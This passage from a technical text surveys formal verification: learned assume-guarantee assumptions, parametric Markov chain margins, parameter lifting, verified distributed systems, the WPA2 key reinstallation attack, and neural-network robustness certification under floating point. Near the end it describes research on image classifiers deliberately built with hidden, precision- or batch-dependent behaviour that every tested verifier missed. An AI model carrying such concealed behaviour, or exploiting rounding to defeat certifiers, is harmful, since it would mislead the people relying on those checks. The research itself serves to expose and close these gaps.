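The search uses M2 to decide which behaviours to add, so it can stop once it has settled the question for that environment. The learned assumption may then reject other environments that are safe. Comparing a written assumption with the learned one may also miss some of the written assumption's unnecessary restrictions. Cobleigh and colleagues note that L* can find the weakest assumption if a test of whether the candidate is complete replaces the check on M2.

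A communication channel made of a sender and a receiver illustrates the difference. The second candidate was enough to prove that inputs and outputs alternate. With a different receiver, which could accept several messages before producing an output, the search needed two more candidates and ended with the weakest assumption.

The search always terminates. Each candidate has more states than the one before, and if the automaton for the weakest assumption has n states, L* produces at most n − 1 incorrect candidates. The number of membership queries grows roughly as kn² + n log m, where k is the number of visible actions and m is the length of the longest counterexample. If the computer runs out of memory, the latest candidate may still give engineers a rough idea of what the component requires.

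### Does splitting a system save work?

Giannakopoulou and colleagues tested their construction on a design model of software that executes plans for NASA's experimental Mars rover K9. They analysed one component, together with its locks, against two properties. The first was that the component and its environment never access a shared variable in conflicting ways. The second was that once the environment has read another variable, the component does not read it until the environment has cleared it. The table gives the number of states at each stage.

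| Property | After composing | After minimising | After propagating errors | Final assumption, with sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting access | 426 | 18 | 10 | 12 |
| Reading before clearing | 524 | 9 | 7 | 7 |

Cobleigh and colleagues later applied the learning method to a property with the same wording as the second one. The method proposed candidate assumptions with 1, 2, 3 and 5 states, then found a real violation. The largest check covered 464 states, about an eighth of the 3,630 in the whole system. But learning took 8.6 seconds, while checking the whole system took 0.5 seconds. In the 2002 analysis, the rest of the rover's software had satisfied the generated assumption, so the two papers probably used different models.

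Other researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about the savings. Alur, Madhusudan and Nam (2005) built a symbolic version of the learning algorithm into the model checker NuSMV and reported significant savings in computation. In *Breaking up is hard to do*, Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2006) tried every way of splitting each of several systems in two, using two verifiers and progressively larger versions of each system.

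Assume-guarantee reasoning handled larger systems than direct checking in only a few cases, and those systems were only a few sizes larger. Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke call this result preliminary but discouraging. I find it stronger evidence than individual success stories because they tried every two-way split, and an engineer who has to guess a good split would probably do worse.

Later work tries to improve the split and the interface. Nam and Alur's *Learning-based Symbolic Assume-guarantee Reasoning with Automatic Decomposition* automates the choice of split. Păsăreanu and colleagues start with a small part of the interface and add actions only when a counterexample shows that the proof needs them. They had the idea after a case study in which a smaller, hand-chosen interface made the method orders of magnitude better than checking the whole system.

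These comparisons measure how fast each method checks one property. Engineers who want to know what a component requires of its environment may compute the assumption even when direct checking is faster, or when they have no model of the environment.

### When the assumption is too large to read

The robot arm's assumption has three states because only one person can enter. If ten people could enter, and the environment's actions recorded who enters and who leaves, the assumption would need a separate state for each possible set of people inside, since the cell is not empty until everyone has left. That makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states while the arm is idle, plus one while the cell is cleared. A sentence can express the same rule, but the construction returns all 1,025 states.

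Hidden steps can also enlarge the assumption. In step 3 of the construction, each state of the result is a set of states that the component might be in. A component with 20 states has about a million such sets, and in the worst case the result grows exponentially with the number of component states. In the rover study, however, propagating the error removed almost all of the uncertainty about the component's state.

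Even a small assumption can be hard to interpret. For the rover's first property, Giannakopoulou and colleagues expected a rule that the environment must hold the lock when it accesses the variable. They were surprised to get a weaker assumption, which also captured the fact that while the environment holds the lock, only it can change the variable. If the environment writes a value and then reads a different one, the assumption goes to the sink, because this cannot happen. A reader looking for the locking rule would have to separate it from such cases.

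Programs can use an assumption even if nobody can read it. A model checker can compare it with a written assumption and return short examples of behavior that the written one wrongly allows or needlessly forbids, and a monitor can track its states.

Abbasi, Ghassemi and Khosravi (2017) note in *Verification of Asynchronous Systems with an Unspecified Component* that the 2002 construction may need a huge number of states or fail to finish when components exchange messages through queues, because an unrestricted environment may send messages in any order and quantity. They first build a stand-in for the missing component from documentation that lists which replies each message can receive. In their two case studies, this gave smaller assumptions in less time. But the method can approve only components whose replies stay within the list, so the documentation becomes an assumption too.

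### Assumptions for a controller that does not exist yet

Synthesis tools generate a controller from a specification. The specification may be impossible to meet because it includes too few assumptions about the environment. For example, no controller can guarantee that the arm moves after every request but never while somebody is in the cell, because a person could walk in and stay forever, or enter while the arm is moving.

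In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) repair specifications that no controller can satisfy. They treat synthesis as a game between the controller and the environment. They first remove a minimal set of the environment's moves, such as a person entering while the arm is moving. Then they add fairness conditions, such as a requirement that anyone inside eventually leaves.

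The new assumption must restrict only the environment. The repaired specification has the form "if the assumption holds, the requirement holds", and a controller could otherwise satisfy it by making the assumption false. For example, a controller that can lock the door could achieve another vacuous success by trapping the person inside, so that the person never leaves and the arm never has to move.

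*Mining Assumptions for Synthesis* (Li, Dworkin and Seshia, 2011) starts from the environment's winning strategy, which can defeat every controller. The method fills in templates to generate candidate assumptions, selects ones that rule out the strategy and tries synthesis again. The result depends on the templates, so it may not be the weakest assumption.

*Mining Assumptions for Software Components using Machine Learning* (Gaaloul et al., 2020) presents EPIcuRus, a tool for existing control software. It runs tests on a component and trains a decision tree to separate the inputs that pass from those that fail. The tree provides candidate conditions on the inputs, and a model checker tries to prove that the component meets its requirement under them. If the proof fails, EPIcuRus generates more tests. A proved condition is sufficient, but a tree that splits on one input at a time can only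 approximate a limit that depends on several inputs together.

### Programs with numbers and systems with probabilities

The 2002 construction and L* both produce finite automata, which may not be enough for a program with unbounded numbers. If any number of people can enter the cell and the environment only counts them, the weakest assumption depends on a count with no upper limit, which no finite automaton can store.

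Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu handle such components by grouping their states. A "may" abstraction has a step between two groups if at least one state in the first group can take it, and a "must" abstraction has the step only if every state in the first group can. The may abstraction includes every behaviour of the component, so a safety property that holds for it also holds for the component. The must abstraction includes only behaviours of the component, so any violation in it can also occur in the component. If neither abstraction is enough to decide, the method divides the groups more finely.

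*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (Frenkel, Grumberg and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that learns assumptions for communicating programs and also repairs the programs. In one example, a program reads a password of at least four digits and sends it to a second program, which doubles it. The property requires the doubled value to differ from the original and not overflow. The input 2⁶³ violates the property because it doubles to 2⁶⁴, which overflows. The method infers that the password must be below 2⁶³ and adds this condition to the first program. The condition is in effect a missing assumption of the second program, which the first now satisfies. The method found a repair within two to five rounds for most of the paper's examples.

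The weakest assumption for such programs may not be a finite automaton, but the method still terminates if the original program satisfies the property. The resulting assumption can also be reused, since any replacement for the first program is safe if the assumption allows everything the replacement does.

For protocols with any number of participants, *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Dardik and Kang, 2025) proves a separate assume-guarantee contract for each component by finding an inductive property of that component alone. The conjunction of these properties is inductive for the whole system.

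One example is a simplified version of two-phase commit, a protocol for agreeing on whether to carry out a database transaction. Several participants report that they are prepared, and a manager then tells them to commit or abort. The participants never disagree if the manager satisfies two assumptions: it does not commit until every participant has prepared, and it never issues both commit and abort. The first matters because a participant that has not yet prepared can abort without telling the manager.

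Dardik and Kang also applied the method to an industrial protocol from the database company MongoDB. They report that existing automatic tools cannot handle this protocol, and their own method needed some human help. They argue that the contracts give insight into each component that a single large invariant does not.

Learning becomes harder when the steps have probabilities. In *Learning Probabilistic Systems from Tree Samples*, Komuravelli, Păsăreanu and Clarke (2012) note that a membership query would have to include the right probabilities, which the learner does not know. They therefore use only counterexamples to proposed assumptions. These counterexamples are trees with a probability on each branch, because a single sequence of actions is not enough to refute a proposed assumption.

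Komuravelli and colleagues prove that no algorithm can solve this learning problem in general. It becomes solvable when the counterexamples come from failed checks in the usual way, because each one then matches an actual partial run of the system. An earlier learning method for probabilistic systems was not guaranteed to finish, because it used a rule that sometimes fails on systems that satisfy the property. The assumptions that Komuravelli and colleagues' method learns are probabilistic models with specific transition probabilities.

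## How far probabilities can drift before a guarantee fails

Komuravelli and colleagues' method learns assumptions that contain specific transition probabilities. Engineers estimate these probabilities from tests or logs, so the true values differ somewhat from the model's and can change after the system goes into service. A guarantee that holds only for the exact numbers is therefore of little use. Several methods calculate how far the numbers can move before a guarantee fails.

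A Markov chain is a transition system in which every step has a probability that depends only on the current state. The probabilities of the steps out of each state add up to 1. A safety property for such a system usually has a threshold, as in "the probability of ever reaching an accident is at most λ".

Suppose a system works on a task in steps while a monitor checks for hazards. If the monitor catches a hazard, the task can resume, but if it misses one, there is an accident.

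| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| Working | done (probability c), hazard (h), working (1 − c − h) |
| Hazard | working (p), accident (1 − p) |
| Done, accident | none |

Suppose that c = 0.1, h = 0.01 and p = 0.99, and that the accident probability must be at most 0.2%. An ordinary model checker would calculate a probability of about 0.1% for these values, but it would not show what happens if the monitor catches only 97% of hazards.

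### Turning the model into a formula

Parametric model checking keeps c, h and p as variables and computes the accident probability as a formula. It does this by removing states one at a time without changing the probability of an accident:

1. Remove the hazard state. A path through it returns to work with probability h·p or ends in an accident with probability h(1 − p). The system therefore stays at work with probability 1 − c − h + hp, which equals 1 − c − h(1 − p).
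2. Remove the loop from working back to working. The system can go round it any number of times before leaving, so divide each probability of leaving by the total probability of leaving, c + h(1 − p).
3. Read off the remaining step from working to accident, which has probability h(1 − p) / (c + h(1 − p)).

The result is always a rational function, one polynomial divided by another. Daws introduced the approach in 2004. He wrote all the paths to the target as a regular expression, a compact notation for sets of sequences, and then evaluated it. This expression can become very large. Hahn, Hermanns and Zhang instead did the arithmetic during the elimination. *Roadmap Document on Stochastic Analysis* (2012) describes how the tool PARAM labels each remaining step directly with its rational function.

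*Parametric Markov Chains* (2017) points out that removing states is essentially Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving linear equations, with polynomials in place of numbers. As with ordinary elimination, the order matters. *Accelerating Parametric Probabilistic Verification* (2013) notes that the running time depends strongly on which states are removed first and on how the program stores the fractions.

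### The monitor's margins

The accident probability is at most λ exactly when h(1 − p) is at most c·λ/(1 − λ). With c = 0.1 and λ = 0.2%, that limit is about 0.0002, and h(1 − p) is currently 0.0001. The guarantee therefore still holds if h or 1 − p roughly doubles, or if c roughly halves, as long as the other two stay the same.

| What changes | Now | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor's catch rate p falls | 0.99 | about 0.98 |
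| Hazard rate h rises | 0.01 | about 0.02 |
| Completion rate c falls | 0.1 | about 0.05 |
| h and the miss rate 1 − p both rise | 0.01 each | about 1.42 times each |
| All three get worse by the same factor | as above | about 1.26 times each |

A monitor that catches 98% of hazards misses twice as many as one that catches 99%. The joint limits in the last two rows are tighter than the single-parameter limits, as they were when the vehicle's brakes and reaction time got worse together. Here the factor is √2.004 ≈ 1.42 for two parameters and ∛2.004 ≈ 1.26 for three.

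The margins shrink further if somebody can choose how the system operates. A Markov decision process is a Markov chain in which some states offer a choice of actions, each with its own probabilities, and a guarantee must hold for every possible choice. Suppose the system also has a fast mode with c = 0.2 and h = 0.03. Always using it gives an accident probability of about 0.15%, which is within the bound, but the monitor's catch rate can now fall only to about 0.987 before the guarantee fails.

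### Covering the parameter space with boxes

The formula makes margins easy to find in a model with four states and three parameters. In larger models it can be too complicated to analyse. Quatmann, Dehnert and colleagues (2016), in *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models*, report that elimination can handle millions of states but copes badly with many parameters, and that an SMT solver often cannot finish the analysis of the resulting function. Their alternative, parameter lifting, never computes the function. It checks a whole box of parameter values at once:

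1. Choose a range for each parameter. Together the ranges form a box.
2. Give every state its own copy of the parameters that its steps use.
3. Replace each copy by a choice between the lowest and highest value in its range. The model is now a Markov decision process with ordinary numbers.
4. Compute the highest and lowest accident probability over all the choices. If the highest is at most λ, the whole box is safe. If the lowest is above λ, the whole box is unsafe.
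5. Otherwise, split the box and check the pieces.

Because of the second step, it is enough to check the extreme values. If one copy of a parameter varies and everything else stays constant, the accident probability is a ratio of two linear functions of that copy. Such a ratio only rises or only falls across the range, so its maximum is at one end. This argument requires that no parameter appears squared or to a higher power in a single step.

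For the monitor, c stays at 0.1, and the hazard rate and the miss rate each range from 1% to 2%. The table shows the result with ranges a quarter of a percentage point wide.

| Hazard rate | Miss rate 1–1.25% | 1.25–1.5% | 1.5–1.75% | 1.75–2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1.25% | safe | safe | split | split |
| 1.25–1.5% | safe | split | split | unsafe |
| 1.5–1.75% | split | split | unsafe | unsafe |
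| 1.75–2% | split | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |

Nine of the sixteen boxes are classified, and the curve between safe and unsafe values runs through the other seven. Splitting those boxes narrows the unclassified strip but never removes it, so tools stop once they have classified most of the space. Quatmann and colleagues aimed to classify 95%. They connected their program to PROPhESY, a tool that chooses which boxes to try. The model checker Storm now includes parameter lifting.

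If the original model already includes choices of action, step 3 turns it into a game between two players, where one picks the actions and the other picks the parameter values.

### When two states share a parameter

Each of the monitor's parameters occurs in only one state, so giving each state its own copy changed nothing. It can change the result in models where several states share a parameter. Quatmann and colleagues give the example of tossing a biased coin twice and getting heads, then tails. If heads has probability x, the probability of this outcome is x(1 − x), which is never more than 25%. When x ranges from 0.3 to 0.6, lifting can use 0.6 for the first toss and 0.3 for the second, even though both tosses use the same coin. This gives a maximum of 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%.

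The separate copies allow every behaviour of the real model and some impossible ones, so any box that passes the check is safe. A safe box may still fail, in which case the tool has to split it. Four equal ranges are enough to prove a bound of 30% for the coin, because the largest of their maximums is about 29%.

*Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of splits by merging steps that use the same parameter before checking any boxes. For the coin, the two tosses become one step with probability x(1 − x), whose true range is 21% to 25%. In one of the paper's two-parameter examples, the real maximum is 17.5%, but using separate copies of the parameters gives 29.4%. Proving a bound of 20% there takes at least six checks without merging and one with it.

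A probability such as x(1 − x) can peak in the middle of x's range, so ordinary lifting does not apply to a merged model. Heck and colleagues instead compute the lowest and highest probability of each step within the box and give the step that interval. This also removes ordinary lifting's requirement that each step be either possible everywhere in the box or impossible everywhere.

The monitor example shows why that restriction existed. If the task never ends (c = 0), the probability of an eventual accident is 1 for any miss rate above zero, but 0 when the miss rate is exactly zero. A calculation that assumes smooth changes can get the wrong answer at this jump. Heck and colleagues deal with the jump by first finding groups of states that the system might never leave.

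### How large a model the tools can handle

The number of parameters limits lifting more than the number of states. These are some of Quatmann and colleagues' results for 95% coverage, with the faster of their two settings in each case:

| Model | Parameters | States | Boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message retransmission protocol | 2 | 20,744 | 195 | 8 s |
| Same protocol, smaller version | 4 | 1,304 | 1,251,220 | 1,597 s |
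| Same protocol | 4 | 20,744 | not finished | over 1 hour |
| Anonymous communication protocol | 2 | 45,421,597 | 119 | 2,935 s |

A job that took eight seconds with two parameters did not finish with four. Checking a single box takes about as long in both cases, but the number of boxes needed to cover the space grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The older tools that Quatmann and colleagues compared did worse. One of them, PRISM, gave wrong answers on several models at its fastest setting because its search relied on an unsound shortcut.

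Heck and colleagues' results are better on some models. They set bounds very close to the best value another method had found, which makes the proof hard. Their program verified a 100-parameter model in under two seconds, using merging and a single box. Without merging, it could not finish a five-parameter version within an hour. On a circuit with two parameters, merging helped greatly for some boxes but took more time than it saved for others. A team with 100 unrelated failure rates should not expect the speed seen on the 100-parameter model, because that model's parameters could be merged or regrouped.

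Another experiment mixed two continuous parameters with 16 yes-or-no design choices, which give 65,536 possible designs. Heck and colleagues verified all the designs together in 0.62 seconds, compared with about 700 seconds for checking them individually. *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (2026) applies lifting to systems with random delays and deadlines, adding parameters where necessary to keep the worst case at a corner of the box.

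Theoretical results surveyed in *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022) suggest that some of the difficulty is permanent. Deciding whether some point in a region meets an "at most λ" bound is exactly as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in several variables has a real root, and nobody knows a fast general method for that. Proving that every point meets the bound is the complementary problem, so it is no easier.

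Jansen and colleagues show how a question about polynomials becomes a question about a Markov chain. The condition y − 2x²y ≥ 5 can be rewritten, by adding 2 and dividing by 8, as

```text
2/8·(1−x)·x·y + 2/8·(1−x)·y + 2/8·(1−y) + 1/8·y  ≥  7/8
```

The left side of the polynomial condition is the probability that a chain reaches its target if it first picks one of four routes, with probabilities 2/8, 2/8, 2/8 and 1/8, and then tosses biased coins along that route. Any method that quickly finds suitable biases would therefore also solve the condition. This chain has no loops, and its steps have simple probabilities such as x and 1 − x, so restricting the models to chains of this kind does not make the problem easier.

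When the number of parameters is fixed, the problem can be solved in polynomial time for Markov chains. For decision processes with the same restriction, *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) shows that the problem is in NP, so a program can quickly check the evidence for a yes answer.

### Intervals fixed in advance

Engineers who already know how uncertain their numbers are can use an interval Markov chain. They give each step a range of probabilities, and the model checker finds the worst combination. Suppose the engineers are confident that c is at least 0.08, h is at most 0.0125 and p is at least 0.9875. The highest accident probability is then about 0.195%, so the guarantee holds for every value they consider possible.

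Verifying an interval chain takes only polynomial time, because each state's transition probabilities vary independently of those of other states. This also means that no two states can share a parameter, which is why the interval version of the coin model has the 42% maximum. The result holds only for the chosen ranges, so to find out how much wider they could be, an engineer has to widen them and run the check again.

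A robust Markov chain replaces the intervals with any set of probabilities that linear inequalities can describe. For example, the engineers might know that hazards are at most one-eighth as likely as the task ending, because both depend on how long a step takes. Adding the condition h ≤ c/8 lowers the worst case from 0.195% to about 0.156%. The model can include this condition because c and h belong to the same state. It could not include a similar condition linking h and p, which belong to different states.

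The intervals usually come from samples. They are commonly computed with Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a range around the observed frequency whose width depends only on the number of samples and the required confidence. With 100 samples and 90% confidence, the range is about 0.12 on each side, so catching 99 hazards out of 100 would be far from enough to show that p is at least 0.98. To shrink the range to 0.01 on each side, the engineers would need a sample of about 15,000 hazards.

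The inequality requires more data than necessary when misses are rare. An exact binomial calculation needs only about 600 hazards, of which the monitor misses six, to support p ≥ 0.98 with 95% confidence. The smaller sample could make the guarantee practical for a system that rarely encounters hazards.

### Ranking parameters by gradient

When a model has hundreds of parameters, analyzing every combination of their values is usually infeasible, but we can still find which parameters matter most near the current estimates. The partial derivative of the accident probability with respect to a parameter measures how fast the probability changes when only that parameter changes. The model checker finds the accident probability by solving a system of linear equations. Differentiating this system gives another with the same coefficients, so computing each derivative takes about as long as the original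 calculation.

Badings, Junges and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains*, also show how to find the few parameters with the largest derivatives without computing every derivative. One of their largest examples has 1.28 million states and 1,000 parameters. Verifying it took 15 minutes, finding the largest derivative took 26, and they estimate that computing all 1,000 derivatives would have taken about ten hours. They could not verify a model of the same size with 10,000 parameters within an hour.

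One of their smaller examples shows how a ranking can mislead. A vehicle collects a package and takes it to a warehouse across five types of terrain. On each type it slips with an unknown probability, which the engineers estimate from samples. The model checker then computes the expected number of steps. The intervals give an upper bound on that number, and the last column shows how one more sample would change the bound.

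| Terrain | Samples | Estimated slip rate | True slip rate | Derivative for slip rate | Change in upper bound per extra sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 16.00 | −2.74 |
| 2 | 36 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 2.93 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 22.96 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 22 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 8.59 | −0.16 |

Another sample from terrain 1 reduces the upper bound far more than another from terrain 4, even though terrain 4 has the largest derivative for the slip rate, because the engineers already have 60 samples from terrain 4 and only 12 from terrain 1. The estimate for terrain 1 also has the largest error, 0.25. Multiplying that error by terrain 1's derivative of 16 gives 4 steps, which is about the whole gap between the model's prediction of 25.5 steps and the true figure of 21.6.

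Badings and colleagues used such rankings to learn models of unknown environments, including a slippery grid with 100 types of terrain and a drone model with 1,053 parameters. The program took 100 samples for each parameter, then repeatedly took more for whichever parameter had the strongest effect on the bound. The bound approached the true value faster than when the program sampled all parameters equally, sampled the widest interval, or weighted the intervals by how often the system visited them. The experiments assumed that the program could sample any parameter at will, which would be harder with a real drone.

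In robust and interval models, the worst case within an interval can switch abruptly from one corner to another, and the derivative does not exist at that point. Badings and colleagues' method detects when this may happen. Models with intervals also take much longer to verify. Badings and colleagues verified one with 20,000 states but could not verify one with 80,000 within an hour.

### A slope is not a margin

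A derivative describes the effect of small changes and can be badly wrong about larger ones. For the monitor, the derivative of the accident probability is about 0.1 for h, −0.1 for p and −0.01 for c. Halving c brings the accident probability to the bound, just as doubling h does, even though the derivative for c is a tenth the size. This is because derivatives compare equal absolute changes, and a change of 0.01 doubles h but is only a tenth of c.

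The guarantee fails when c falls to about 0.05, and at 0 an accident is certain. Extrapolating the slope for c predicts an accident probability of just under 0.2% even when c is 0, which wrongly implies that the guarantee survives any slowdown. For h the same extrapolation is almost exact, because the accident probability is nearly proportional to h. The gradient alone doesn't show which extrapolation is accurate.

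A parameter can matter even if its derivative is zero. The slip rate on terrain 3 has a derivative of zero and no effect at any value, because the vehicle never visits that terrain on its route. For the coin, the probability of heads then tails also has a derivative of zero at x = 0.5, but a guarantee that this probability is at least 22% fails if x drifts to 0.3. A team can use gradients to decide which parameters to examine, then use boxes to establish how far those parameters can move.

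### Parameters that move together

A box covers every combination of values within its ranges, so it remains valid when parameters are correlated, whereas margins for single parameters do not. Heavy rain might make hazards both more frequent and harder to detect. The relevant limit for the monitor would then be 1.42 times for each parameter, rather than the single-parameter margin of 2 times.

Correlation can also make the estimates wrong. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with hazard and miss rates of 0.2% each, and half are hard, with rates of 1.8% each. The average hazard rate is 1%. If engineers test the monitor on equal numbers of hazards from easy and hard tasks, it catches 99%. The formula then gives an accident probability of 0.1%. The actual probability is about 0.16%, because most hazards occur in the hard tasks, where the monitor misses the largest share of them. For hard tasks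 alone it is about 0.32%, which exceeds the bound.

The model goes wrong because it has a single working state for both easy and hard tasks. Splitting that state in two fixes the problem, but only if somebody notices that the difference matters. Somebody also has to notice when the model lacks a step. Suppose one kind of hazard bypasses the monitor and causes an accident directly. If this happens about once in 10,000 steps, it uses up the whole margin between 0.1% and 0.2%. Tests of the monitor would still show that it catches 99% of hazards, because this kind never reaches it, and varying c, h and p within their measured ranges would not reveal the missing step.

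## Assumptions built into the model itself

Cores, cut sets, axiom lists and margins don't reveal omissions like the missing step in the monitor's model, because they work only on formulas that somebody wrote. A countermodel likewise gives values only to the variables in those formulas.

The braking formula, v·t + v²/(2a), assumes that the obstacle stands still. Suppose instead that it approaches at 5 m/s. A vehicle travelling at 10 m/s takes 1 s to react and 2 s to brake, and in those 3 s it covers 20 m while the obstacle covers 15 m. The total of 35 m exceeds the sensors' 30 m range, so the vehicle is still moving when the two meet, even though P1 to P4 are all true. Adding P5 helps, because a vehicle at 8 m/s stops in 2.6 s, soon enough for an obstacle that approaches at up to 6 m/s. If the obstacle approaches at 7 m/s, the distance needed is 32.6 m, and the guarantee fails even though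 every premise on the list is true.

Deleting premises does not reveal that the model assumes stationary obstacles, because the obstacle's speed is not a variable. If the engineers delete all six premises, the solver returns counterexamples with fast vehicles, slow reactions and weak brakes, but never one with a moving obstacle. If they gave the stopping-distance formula its own switch, the solver would class it as MUST, because without it the distance could be anything, but this would not show that the formula is wrong for moving obstacles. In Lean the formula would probably be a definition, and `#print axioms` does not list definitions.

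Models leave things out in different ways. A state space omits anything not represented by a variable, such as the obstacle's speed. A transition relation omits any event not represented by a step, such as a message arriving twice. An abstraction merges different cases, as the monitor's model merged easy and hard tasks.

Many omissions are harmless. The braking model has no variable for rain, but rain mainly affects the deceleration, which P3 already covers. If a wet road makes P3 false, the engineers can see which premise to check. Leaving out the obstacle's speed is worse because the formula then fixes it at zero, and this assumption is not among the premises.

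### Three verified distributed systems

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system stores data on several servers that must stay consistent despite crashes and network faults. The IronFleet and Verdi developers aimed to prove linearizability, meaning that clients see the results a single server would have given. The Chapar developers aimed to prove causal consistency, meaning that a client who sees the effect of an update can also see the update.

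Fonseca and colleagues read the code, wrote tests and simulated faults that real networks and disks can produce. They found 16 bugs, none in the protocols that keep the servers consistent. A year of bug reports for four unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. The unverified systems were larger and had many more users, so the total bug counts are not comparable. Still, the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is good evidence that the proofs prevented them.

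The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools and the shim layer, which is the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk.

| Where | Bugs | Example of an assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer: communication | 5 | One read from the network returns a whole request |
| Shim layer: disk | 3 | A crash never leaves a log entry half written |
| Shim layer: resource limits | 3 | A message can be any size |
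| Specification | 2 | The specification demands everything that users expect |
| Verification tools | 3 | The build tool notices when the prover crashes |

Chapar's algorithms rely on a reliable network, so the model has no step in which a message arrives twice. The real servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. In one test, a client wrote "NA" and then replaced it with "Request", and a second client read "Request" and wrote "Reply". A duplicate of the first update then arrived late, and the server applied it again. A third client saw "Reply" next to "NA", which violates causal consistency. The developers answered that causal consistency holds if communication behaves as their model describes. That is correct, but the proof does not cover a network that duplicates messages.

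One of Verdi's bugs came from code that Rocq had generated from a verified function. The function lists the entries that a lagging server has missed, and it calls itself once per entry. When a server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack memory and crashed the server that was trying to bring the lagging one up to date. Functions in Rocq have no stack to exhaust, so the proof could not cover this failure, and the assumption of unlimited memory did not appear as an axiom.

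A specification can also omit a property that users may expect. IronFleet's server discarded duplicate requests, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues turned the feature off by changing seven lines, and the program still verified. The developers disagreed that this was a bug, because their definition of linearizability does not require a server to carry out each request exactly once. They added a comment to the specification saying so. The proof was valid, but it did not guarantee exactly-once execution.

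The developers had fixed, or agreed to patch, six of the 16 bugs by the time the study appeared. For Chapar, they suggested either dropping UDP or adding acknowledgements, so that the network behaves more like the model. They also suggested modeling reordered messages instead, so that the proof covers more of what the network does.

### The Wi-Fi handshake

When a device joins a Wi-Fi network that uses the WPA2 security standard, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key. In the conference talk *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, Vanhoef (2017) recalled why this handshake had appeared secure. Nobody had found an attack in over a decade, apart from password guessing. Researchers had proved that the key stays secret, and others had proved that the encryption protocol is secure.

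In *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, Vanhoef and Piessens showed that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using. The encryption combines the key with a number that must never repeat while the key is in use. Reinstalling the key resets this number, so the device repeats numbers it has already used, and an eavesdropper may be able to decrypt some of its traffic.

Neither proof contained a mistake. The handshake proof dealt with who knows the key, and its result did not depend on how often a device installs the key. The encryption proof assumed that the numbers never repeat. In the terms of the two-component rule, researchers had shown that encryption is secure if its environment satisfies this assumption, but nobody had shown that the handshake satisfies it. A core for the encryption proof could have classed "numbers never repeat" as MUST, but a core for the handshake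 proof could not have mentioned it.

The remedy was to stop devices from reusing the numbers when they receive the same key again. Researchers then built a larger model in Tamarin, a prover for security protocols, which included the numbers and let an attacker exploit repeated ones. Without the countermeasures, the model exhibited the key reinstallation attacks that the older proofs had missed. With the countermeasures, the researchers proved that the keys stay secret and that the handshake authenticates both sides. The work took about 12 person-months, much of it spent working out what the Wi-Fi standard required.

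### Neural networks that round their numbers

A robustness verifier tries to prove that a neural network gives an input the same label as every other input within some distance ε. Most verifiers treat the network as a function on real numbers, but computers run networks in floating point, which rounds the result of each operation. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in single precision but 1 in double precision. The order of operations can also change the answer. The real-number model has no variable for precision or order.

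Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed early on that floating-point rounding errors can invalidate a verifier's results. They took 64 images that a verifier had certified as robust, adjusted their brightness so that they were only just robust, and tested five routines for running the networks. In 82 of the 320 combinations of image and routine, they found a nearby image with a different label, which the verifier had ruled out. The fastest routine, which has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of these cases, and one of the others for eight.

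Szász and colleagues studied networks in which an attacker has built in behaviour that depends on how the computer does its arithmetic. One network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another classified 0.11% correctly when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them ten at a time, on the same graphics processor and software. All ten verifier set-ups they tested missed the hidden behaviour in the precision-dependent network and in the hardest of the networks that depend on the order of operations.

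Even when a verifier computes in exact arithmetic, its result describes a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, whereas deployed networks run in floating point. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested a certifier that has a formal proof of correctness and computes without rounding. It uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the gap between the winning score and a rival's can shrink as the input changes. The certifier accepts an input as robust to changes of size up to ε if the gap is more than L·ε. Its developers had stated that its certificates assume a network running in real arithmetic.

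Murray found false certificates for three ordinary image classifiers, but only at values of ε between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. At the usual values, his search found no false certificate for any test image. He then altered the networks' parameters so that the rounding errors grew about a millionfold while the certificates barely changed. The certifier still accepted 9,549 of 10,000 handwritten digits, and the search refuted 24 of those certificates. On the other two altered networks, the search refuted 204 and 370 certificates (2.5% and 7.9%). The search can miss cases, so there may be more false certificates.

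A larger Lipschitz constant can't fix this, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray adds a separate allowance E for rounding, valid for every input within ε. The certifier then accepts an input only if the gap exceeds L·ε + E. Suppose the gap is 2.0, L is 5 and ε is 0.3, so L·ε is 1.5. The certifier accepts the input if E is 0.1 and rejects it if E is 0.6. Before deployment, one can tighten E by also running the network in higher precision and measuring the actual error.

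The table shows the effect on single-precision networks. Each figure is the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and the tool also certifies. To Murray's knowledge, ERAN is the only other public verifier that accounts for floating point in networks of this size.

| Data | Murray, real numbers | Murray, floating point | Murray, with measurement | ERAN, real numbers | ERAN, floating point |
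|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
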